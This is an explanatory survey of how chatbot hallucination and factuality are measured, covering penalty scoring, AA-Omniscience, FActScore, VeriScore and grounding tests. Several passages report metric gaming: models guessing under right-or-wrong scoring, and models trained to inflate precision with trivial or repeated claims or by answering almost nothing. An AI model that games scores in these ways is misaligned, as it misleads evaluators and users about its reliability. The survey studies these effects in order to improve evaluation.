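Kalai and colleagues want a penalty for wrong answers added to established benchmarks, including those for programming. They doubt that adding separate tests for hallucination would be enough. If a model that admits uncertainty does better on one specialised test but worse on the dozen that dominate the rankings, developers still have reason to prefer a model that guesses.

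Even with web search, a model can fail to find the answer, and under right-or-wrong scoring it then does better by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

The proposal also relies on models being able to estimate roughly how likely they are to be right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence on SimpleQA questions. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was consistently lower than it. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80% when it is actually 50% would answer under a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, and lose an average of 1 point per question. The penalty would therefore lower the scores of overconfident models, which is a reason to use it.

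Kalai and colleagues concede that three grades are crude. The grades don't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones, or give credit for a useful hedge such as "sometime in autumn" when the question asks for a birthday.

The proof concerns the best strategy for taking a test. It doesn't establish how much real models guess because of benchmark scores and how much because of other causes, such as users who prefer confident answers. Developers can choose caution even while most benchmarks reward guessing, as the release of gpt-5-thinking-mini shows. That model was slightly less accurate than o4-mini but guessed far less.

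### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the unclear ones. For instance, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020. Automation makes it easier to add and update questions, but their wording may favor GPT-5 and related models.

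The models get no documents or tools. The instructions ask for just the answer and tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The grader uses the three SimpleQA grades plus a fourth, "partially correct", for accurate answers with the wrong level of detail. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The main score is

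Omniscience Index = 100 × (*C* − *W*) ÷ all questions

Artificial Analysis's Omniscience Index ranges from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' formula, although the instructions don't include the size of the penalty. Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all replies that were not fully correct.

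In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were slightly more accurate, at 39% compared with Claude's 36%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. By the formula, GPT-5's score was about −10.

A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

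The scores have since risen sharply. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which removes questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it than on the first version, so the progress since 2025 is probably larger than the raw scores suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports results from late October, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the newer result for Claude Fable 5.2. The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones:

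| Model | Index | Accuracy | Wrong ÷ not fully correct | Wrong ÷ all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The words in brackets are reasoning settings, which control how much computation the model uses before it answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index and accuracy, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly and declines to answer far more often.

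The better choice depends on how harmful an error is. With the index's penalty of 1, Fable scores clearly higher. With a penalty of 3, the two models score about the same, at roughly 0.43 and 0.44 points per question, and with higher penalties Carbon scores higher. A company whose bot can pass a declined question to an employee might choose Carbon, while someone who can easily check each answer might prefer Fable.

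A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate in the current standings, at 8%.

News reports often leave out how a hallucination rate is defined. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports the figure as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates, and compares it with error rates from summarisation tests. The 4.2%, which appears to come from the medium reasoning setting, is a share of only the replies that were not fully correct. Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly (4.2% × 55%), which is better than the article implies.

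### Asking the same question again

A chatbot can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

A test that asks each question once can estimate average accuracy well. Jackson and colleagues repeated the AA-Omniscience test ten times with several models, and the overall scores barely changed. But a model's answers to individual questions can change between runs even when its average score doesn't, since a question it gets right only in the first run may offset one it gets right only in the second.

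Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times and recorded the most common answer. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely the answer was to be right. For o1-preview, the best-calibrated model they tested, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer it gave 70 times out of 100 was correct about 70% of the time. Evaluators can use this method to find questions on which a model is guessing, even without an answer key. It won't expose an error that a model makes consistently, such as stating an old refund rule that appears throughout its training text.

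Full Fact's daily questions to public chatbots also test for consistency, which Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines as giving materially the same answer over time and however the question is worded. The questions range from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. In the answers it has graded so far, Full Fact found a handful of clear consistency failures, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. None of the chatbots repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions.

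Full Fact is right to score consistency separately from factuality, because a chatbot that gives the same outdated benefit rate every day is consistent but wrong. A changed answer can also be correct if the rate has changed. Asking the question daily can show when the answer changed, but graders need an answer key for each date to tell whether the change was an improvement.

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026, measures whether models repeatedly succeed at easy tasks. It has 544 prompts, some with images, in families of four related prompts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that people find straightforward and would be surprised to see a leading model fail. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

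The results for the top five of the 18 models depend heavily on how much consistency the score requires:

| Score | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96–98% |
| At least one success across the tries for a family | 100% |
| Consistent success across the tries for a family | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on consistent success, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

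For the best models, much of the drop comes from requiring success on all four tries. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try will succeed on all four 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter score is mostly another way to express a 3% error rate, but it is useful when a single failure matters. If a rail bot answers the refund question correctly 97% of the time and 1,000 passengers ask it, about 30 will get a wrong answer.

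Humanity's First Exam is also only partly a test of factual knowledge. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception tasks, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often a text chatbot states false facts. But a company that repeats and rewords its own policy questions can use the same scoring method and report both the average accuracy and the share of questions the bot always gets right.

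### What a short answer leaves out

Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones. Accuracy could differ between the two for several reasons.

A model's SimpleQA score may not predict its accuracy in long answers, because the evaluator chooses the fact that each short question tests, while the model chooses most of the facts in a long answer. The model may be more accurate than it was on SimpleQA if it keeps to well-known facts, or less accurate if it adds obscure details that nobody requested. A longer answer also gives it more chances to make a mistake.

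Short tests also leave most of the text around the answer ungraded. One of the correct replies to the World Cup question in Wei and colleagues' paper adds the minutes in which Weghorst scored. The reference answer contains only the name, so under the grading rules the reply would pass even if the minutes were wrong. Likewise, a rail bot that answers "until departure" could pass even if its next sentence gives a false reason or exception. AA-Omniscience avoids the problem by asking for the answer without an explanation, but customers usually get the explanation too.

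Short questions also don't test whether a model can combine facts. A model may give the correct departure time, ticket type and refund deadline when asked for each, yet give the wrong answer about a particular passenger's refund. Because each question is about one specific fact, the test can't show whether a model would mention an important exception without being asked.

The questions and conditions also differ from normal use. Answering from memory, gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong, but trainers had selected those questions because earlier models failed them. In OpenAI's test on typical ChatGPT prompts, only 4.5% of the model's claims contained an error, but that test counted whatever claims the model made, and it could look them up on the web. OpenAI calls both figures a hallucination rate.

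## Checking long answers claim by claim

Because a chatbot chooses most of the facts in a long answer, the evaluator has to find the claims before checking them. Researchers call this approach "decompose-then-verify", and since 2023 it has been the usual way to measure the factuality of long answers.

### The procedure on one answer

Suppose a passenger asks the rail company's chatbot about refunds on a standard single, and it replies:

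> I'm sorry to hear your plans have changed. You can get a refund on a standard single until departure, minus a £10 fee. After that it isn't refundable, but you can claim compensation for a delay within 90 days. The refund form is on our website, and it's very easy to use.

The evaluator, or more often a language model, first splits the reply into statements that each contain one piece of information. This reply contains seven, including the expression of sympathy and the remark that the form is easy to use.

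Each statement must then make sense on its own. A checker who sees only "After that it isn't refundable" can't tell what "that" and "it" mean, so the statement becomes "A standard single isn't refundable after departure."

Next, the evaluator drops whatever nobody could prove true or false, in this case the sympathy and the praise for the form. Five claims remain. For each one, the evaluator looks for evidence and reaches a verdict. The evidence here is the company's current rules:

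| Claim | What the rules contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger can get a refund on a standard single until departure. | the same deadline | supported |
| The company deducts £10 from a refund on a standard single. | a fee of £5 | refuted |
| A standard single isn't refundable after departure. | the same rule | supported |
| A passenger can claim compensation for a delay within 90 days. | the same deadline | supported |
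| The refund form is on the company's website. | nothing about the form | no evidence |

The last step combines the verdicts. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, so this reply scores 3 of 5, or 60%. But only one of the other two claims is known to be wrong. If the evaluator opens the website and finds the form, precision rises to 80% and the claim-level error rate is 20%.

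### FActScore, LongFact and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied this procedure to biographies, asking three systems to write about 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific facts that few people dispute. Annotators corrected an automatic split of each answer into facts. Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A system's FActScore is its average precision over the requests it didn't decline.

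| System | Facts per answer | Requests declined | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 40.8 | 9.3% | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems were also less accurate towards the end of an answer, which a test with short answers can't detect.

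The published label counts show that irrelevant facts lower a FActScore as much as unsupported ones, so PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% doesn't mean that 28.5% of its facts were false. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results, and without the irrelevant facts its score would be about 85%. Unsupported facts aren't always false either. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's and found that a specific sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13. Five were subjective statements, and three were annotators' mistakes.

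The manual check cost about $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues automated it. A language model split each answer into facts, a search program found Wikipedia passages, and a model labeled each fact as supported or not supported by those passages. The best automatic version for each system came within 1.4 percentage points of the human score, but no single version was best for all three systems.

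LongFact, released in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It contains 2,280 prompts on 38 topics for long answers about either particular things, such as a person or place, or broad concepts. Its automatic checker, SAFE, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. According to Fan and colleagues, SAFE writes a search query for each claim and uses the results to write the next query. After five searches, it labels the claim as supported or not supported by the results.

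Leading models now make few errors on these prompts. Fan and colleagues put the GPT-5 family's error rate on LongFact at about 1%, even without web search. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a test on LongFact and FActScore prompts that used o3 to list the relevant claims and check them on the web in batches of ten. In this test, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 itself. With error rates this low, a checker that misjudges even 2% of claims could hide the difference between two models.

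Weaker models can still score poorly on these prompts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of only 35% for biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The best models can also score poorly on harder material. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tests whether models can work out the conclusions of medical evidence reviews. On 185 recent reviews, the best of seven models released by September 2026, gpt-6.1-sol, had a factual precision of 44% and a recall of 45%.

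### Precision and F1@K

Precision alone favours answers that say little. A bot that makes one safe statement and stops has perfect precision. LongFact therefore uses a score called F1@K, which also counts how many supported claims an answer contains. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

precision *P* = *S* ÷ *T*

recall *R* = *S* ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

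*K* is the number of supported claims that earns full recall, and the score is 0 if there are none. With *K* = 20, three answers compare as follows:

| Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 30 of 40 | 10 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The answer with ten unsupported claims gets the highest score, and the one with none gets the lowest. This ranking is acceptable if the reader wants broad coverage and will check each claim before using it. A journalist collecting leads for a profile might be willing to sort 30 good facts from 10 doubtful ones. The ranking is bad for a passenger or patient who may act on any single claim and can't tell which ones are wrong.

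The evaluator can change the ranking by choosing a *K* that fits the question. A passenger who asks about one ticket may need only two facts. With *K* = 2, the two-claim answer scores 1.00, the ten-claim answer 0.89 and the forty-claim answer 0.86.

A large *K* also encourages guessing. As long as *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*)

and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 would gain, on average, from any addition with more than about a 27% chance of being supported. The F-score for SimpleQA creates the same incentive. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, an addition helps only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision.

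Published scores depend heavily on *K*. Bang and colleagues cite LongFact results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with *K* = 64 but 66.4 with *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with *K* = 64 because it included fewer facts. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets *K* to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for everyday ChatGPT prompts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also reports a VeriScore but uses the median number of supported claims, so its results aren't comparable with those in *VERISCORE*. Under either rule, a model's score depends on which other models are tested. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the other models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

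Counting claims also can't show whether an answer includes the right ones. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace the target number with a list of facts from documents retrieved for the question. A language model rates each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, and recall becomes

weighted recall = total importance of the facts the answer covers ÷ total importance of all the listed facts

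This measures completeness better, but unlike a list written by experts, it depends on the retrieved documents and the model's ratings.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) applies importance weights to precision as well. If the three claims about refunds and the fee in the rail reply each have a weight of 3 and the other two each have a weight of 1, the wrong fee reduces precision to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, compared with 80% with equal weights. Choosing these weights requires judgement, as does giving the fee and the location of the form equal weight.

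### How the splitting changes the score

The rail reply had a precision of 80% once the evaluator had found the form, but the same reply can score differently depending on how the splitter divides it into claims. If the splitter keeps the refund deadline and the fee together as one claim, the wrong fee makes the whole claim fail, and precision is 3 of 4, or 75%. If it separates them and also extracts "A standard single is a ticket", "The company has a website" and "The company has a refund form", precision is 7 of 8, or 88%.

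*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore results vary with the splitting method. It recommends discarding any extracted claim that the original sentence doesn't support, so that the splitter's errors don't count against the chatbot. Such errors now seem rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that didn't make sense alone. But even faithful splitting can be inconsistent. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

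It is also hard to choose how much detail to include in each claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Shortening this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the date and the exclusion, and a checker may reject it after finding a figure for another year. If the claim keeps both details, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail, even if the rest is right.

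TriQua separates the main statement from its qualifiers but keeps them linked. The sentence about France has three scored parts (the population, the year and the exclusion), so an answer with only the year wrong gets two of three points. Repeated parts count only once. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the checking model, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. This is a small gain, and the human scores were based on very small claims, which may favour a method that counts in small parts. A more practical benefit is that the evaluator can see which detail was wrong.

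Some sentences are ambiguous, so there is no single correct way to split them into claims. Claimify, a method from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), identifies sentences with several plausible meanings that can't be resolved from context. The paper also proposes three tests for any splitter: whether the original text implies each claim, whether the claims cover everything checkable, and whether missing context would change a verdict. The original text implied 99% of Claimify's claims.

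### Opinions that get checked as facts

FActScore and SAFE are meant to check everything in an answer. This works for biographies, but not for answers that mix facts with advice, examples and opinions. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". No search result is likely to support the first, so it unfairly lowers precision, while the second raises precision without giving the reader any useful information. SAFE has a step for removing irrelevant claims, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed claims worth checking.

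VeriScore extracts only claims about a single event or state that someone could verify, along with the details needed to identify it. The model that extracts the claims sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace words like "it" with what they refer to as it extracts each claim. In its developers' evaluation, three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with another method's on several kinds of text and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

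The number of claims VeriScore extracted also varied sensibly with the type of text, with about 2.3 per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books but only 0.03 in short stories. Scoring 400 answers with commercial models cost $1,038 in 2024, so Song and colleagues trained smaller, free models to do the work.

In the VeriScore results for 16 models, a model's rank on biographies often differed from its rank on other tasks, such as explaining things to a layperson, so a company should test models on its own kind of question.

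### Repeated, trivial and irrelevant claims

A model can raise its precision by repeating itself or stating the obvious. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would have a perfect FActScore.

Their remedy, Core, selects claims before anyone checks them. It first gives each claim a weight:

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given obvious facts about the subject)

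Anyone who knows that the subject is a person would already expect "Biden is a human" to be true, so its probability is close to 1 and its weight is close to 0. Among the sets of claims where no claim implies another, Core then picks the one with the greatest total weight, so ten versions of one fact count at most once.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write biographies full of trivial or repeated facts:

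| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without Core, GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 28 points higher than Mistral-7B's normal answers. Core fixed the ranking and lowered the scores of normal biographies only slightly. It lowered the precision of normal medical answers more, from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with and without Core shouldn't be compared.

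Informative claims can also be irrelevant, such as facts about railway history in an answer about refunds. Core removes these claims only if the evaluator adds a relevance check. Amatya and colleagues applied such a check to VeriScore results. For models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. The real effect is probably smaller, because the language model that judged relevance was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

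The problem gets worse when developers train models to score well. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with five published methods for improving factuality. One method's reward rose with the number of supported claims, including true but irrelevant ones. On a common set of tests, none of the five clearly improved on the original model, apart from one small gain and one misleading result. The misleading result was the highest precision on biographies, which the model got by averaging only 0.6 claims per answer. Amatya and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside precision.

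### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims separately can miss a falsehood that comes from how they are combined. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) describe a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A summary that puts the evening with John first makes that evening seem to have provoked the violence, even though each event happened.

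Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. They split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had a language model write a smooth story in the new order. A checker with access to the source text then scored the true and altered versions. The result is the probability that the checker scores a true version higher than an altered one, so a checker that can't tell them apart gets 50%.

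FActScore got 50.5%. The language model GPT-4o mini did better, at 64.2%, when it simply read the whole summary and the source. Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the facts:

DoveScore = *a* × *E* × *O* + (1 − *a*) × *D*

Here *E* is the share of events that are correct, *O* is how well their order matches the source, *D* is the share of other facts that are correct, and *a* is the share of all facts that are events. If every event is correct but the order is exactly reversed, *O* is 0 and the events add nothing to the score. DoveScore reached 65.3%, almost 15 points above FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o mini given the whole text. An evaluator would lose little by using the simpler whole-text method, at least with that model.

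DoveScore also covers only misleading order. Suppose the rail bot tells a passenger who missed a train, "Many passengers have received refunds after departure." This is true if the company cancelled those passengers' trains, but the passenger who asked will wrongly conclude that they can get a refund too. To catch such an answer, someone has to read it together with the question and consider what the passenger would believe afterwards.

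### When the evidence doesn't settle a claim

Most claims that these methods label "unsupported" have not been shown to be false. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with up to ten Google results each. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted only 9. For the other 135, some part of the claim had no evidence or the results conflicted. VeriScore counts these 135 claims and the 9 contradicted ones as unsupported, so only 6% of the 144 unsupported claims were contradicted.

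One cause is that the search service behind SAFE and VeriScore returns only a page's title and a short snippet. Fan and colleagues note that the passage that settles the claim may be in a table, a footnote or elsewhere on the page, which leads the checker to reject a true claim. A snippet can also make a false claim look true. For example, "Claim within 90 days", cut from a page about delay compensation, seems to support the rail bot's false promise of a refund.

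Newer checkers use more of each source. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact uses sections of full documents instead of snippets. *DeepFact* (2026) uses the whole answer to interpret each claim, then queries each document it finds for details that a summary might omit. Fan and colleagues' checker also opens full web pages and PDFs.

Giving a checker more text to search doesn't remove all its errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested short claims that had known evidence in Wikipedia. One checker got 57 of 66 right when it searched a small collection that annotators had selected, and 56 when it searched a full copy of Wikipedia. The size of the collection therefore can't explain most of its mistakes.

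The source used to check claims can affect measured precision more than the choice of model does. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of models changed. Jafari and colleagues retrieved documents once for each question, rather than for each claim, and measured a precision of 8% for biographies by Llama-3.1-8B. Amatya and colleagues searched the web for each claim and measured 35% for the same model. The two studies used different sets of people and different checkers, but a gap this large suggests the lower figure mostly reflects missing evidence.

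*FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia had very little effect on its LongFact results. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.93 between the two methods' counts of supported claims, and 0.82 for unsupported ones. A correlation can stay high even if one method always finds fewer supported claims, so this result doesn't rule out a large change in precision.

In *LLMpedia* (2026), the checker may call a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict is "insufficient". This rule reduces a checker's tendency to treat missing evidence as contradiction and report too many claims as false.

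For a company's own policies, however, a claim's absence from the source can show that the claim is false. If a complete and current list of fees doesn't include a fee the bot mentioned, that fee doesn't exist. The evaluator should decide before grading which sources are complete enough to be used this way.

Rejected claims are also worth rechecking. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. An evaluator who can recheck only some claims by hand will find more of the checker's mistakes among the rejected ones.

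## Checking answers against supplied or cited documents

In most company chatbots, a search program picks passages from the company's documents when a customer asks a question, and the language model writes its reply from them rather than from memory alone. Developers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It makes checking easier, because the evaluator already has the text that should support each claim, but checking is still necessary. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that models often add unsupported details or contradict the passages even when the search has found relevant ones.

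### Testing whether a document supports a claim

The basic test is whether a reader who accepts the document must also accept the claim. Suppose the rail company's rules contain the sentence "The fee for refunding a standard single is £5." Three claims relate to it differently:

| Claim | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|
| The company charges for refunding a standard single. | the rule entails it |
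| The fee for refunding a standard single is £10. | the rule contradicts it |
| The fee for refunding a return ticket is £5. | neither |

Only the first claim is grounded, though the third may still be true.

Evaluators automate the test in three main ways. The oldest uses an entailment model, a classifier trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled with the relations in the table. The model gives the probability that one text follows from the other, and the evaluator chooses a threshold above which a claim counts as supported. A higher threshold accepts fewer unsupported claims but rejects more supported ones. Commercial tools offer similar settings. For example, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes an answer, a list of source texts and a citation threshold.

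Entailment models need little compute, but Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that such specialised classifiers either accept only short texts or can't do the reasoning that some claims require. A common workaround for the length limit is to split a long document into passages and keep the best match, but this can hide an exception. For example, if one page makes singles refundable until departure and another excludes the cheapest fares, the first page alone seems to support the claim "All singles are refundable until departure."

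The second method turns the claim into a question and looks for the answer in the document. The third gives a language model the whole document, the whole answer and written grading instructions. In one set of instructions that Jacovi and colleagues use, the grader labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or, for sentences such as greetings, not in need of support. For a "supported" or "contradictory" label, the grader must also copy out the relevant passage, so a person can quickly check the label.

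### From word overlap to attribution

Dialogue researchers developed these methods for chatbots that discuss a topic with a text about it, such as those trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. In 2021 Shuster and colleagues used Knowledge F1, which applies word overlap to the source text instead of a human reply:

Knowledge F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reply + words in the source text)

This improved on BLEU, because a reply could score well without resembling what a particular person had written. But copying the source's wording still raises the score. If the source text is "Claim delay compensation within 90 days", the false reply "Claim ticket refunds within 90 days" shares four of its six words with the source and scores 0.67. The true reply "You can apply for money up to 90 days after late trains" shares only two words and scores 0.22.

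Q², which Honovich and colleagues published in the same year, checks the details of a reply through questions and answers. From the false reply above, it might select "90 days" and generate the question "Within how long can you claim ticket refunds?" A second model then looks for the answer in the source text. An entailment model compares the two answers, so a change of wording need not count as an error. If the second model finds no answer, or a different one, the reply loses credit for that detail. The final score is the average over all the questions. Q² therefore handles paraphrase better than Knowledge F1 and can show which detail is wrong. Its weakness is that an error by any model in the chain can distort the score. A badly worded question can make a correct reply fail, and the answering model might let the false reply pass by returning "90 days" even though the source text is about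 compensation.

BEGIN, a benchmark by Dziri and colleagues, tests the automatic scores used to check replies against a source. It contains about 12,000 replies from dialogue systems, which annotators labelled as fully attributable to the source, not fully attributable, or generic. Dziri and colleagues ran eight scores on these replies and found that the scores relied on misleading cues, couldn't reliably separate a faithful rewording from an unsupported claim, and did worse on longer sources. After BEGIN, developers of new scores could be expected to show that their scores agreed with people's judgements on difficult cases.

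Rashkin and colleagues defined when a source supports a reply, in a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). An annotator first decides whether the reply is understandable in its context. If it is, the annotator puts "According to the source" in front of it and decides whether the resulting sentence is true. "According to last year's rules, a standard single ticket is refundable for 90 days" passes if those rules gave 90 days, even if the current rules differ. AIS therefore measures groundedness, not factuality. Jacovi and colleagues use it to define a grounded answer.

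Dziri and colleagues then rewrote Wizard of Wikipedia to create FaithDial, a training dataset of about 50,000 turns in 5,500 conversations. Developers can use it to train both chatbots and classifiers that detect unsupported replies.

### Scoring by claim with RAGAS

RAGAS, a free toolkit that Es and colleagues introduced in 2023, brought the language-model grader to ordinary company chatbots. Its faithfulness score applies the split-and-check procedure for long answers to the passages that the bot retrieved:

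faithfulness = statements in the answer that the retrieved passages support ÷ all statements in the answer

If the bot had retrieved the company's rules before writing the rail reply in the previous section, the reply's faithfulness score would again be 3 of 5, or 0.6.

A bot's answer can be faithful to a passage without addressing the question, so RAGAS also scores relevance. A language model generates several questions from the answer, and RAGAS measures how similar they are to the user's question. If the user asks "Is my ticket refundable?" and the bot answers about luggage, the generated questions will also be about luggage, and the similarity will be low.

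Es and colleagues tested the faithfulness score on pairs of answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. In 95% of the pairs, the answer with the higher score was the one human annotators chose. The test was fairly easy because one answer in each pair came from a model that hadn't been given the page. It is harder to detect a single wrong number in an answer from a company chatbot that was given the right page.

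### Scoring whole answers with FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding is stricter than RAGAS because one unsupported claim makes the whole answer fail. It has 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a human-written request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine, law and retail.

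A model could do well on support alone by writing almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully grounded and useless. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore describes two checks in sequence: one for whether the answer addresses the request, and one for whether the document supports it. With *N* answers and *J* graders, the score is

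factuality score = (1 ÷ *NJ*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *eᵢgᵢⱼ*

where *eᵢ* is 1 if answer *i* addresses the request and 0 otherwise, and *gᵢⱼ* is 1 if grader *j* finds no unsupported claim in it. "Factuality" is a misleading name for this score, which measures groundedness.

In the first version, an answer failed the request check only if all three graders rejected it. The check lowered the nine models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points, which moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. It removes the emptiest answers but doesn't establish that the remaining ones are complete.

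The second version, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes, keeps the prompts but replaces the graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It is one of four tests in a larger suite, whose headline "FACTS Score" is the plain average of the four. Three of them bear on text chatbots, and the fourth is about images. These are some of the results from December 2025, which predate the current leading models:

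| Model | From a supplied document | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

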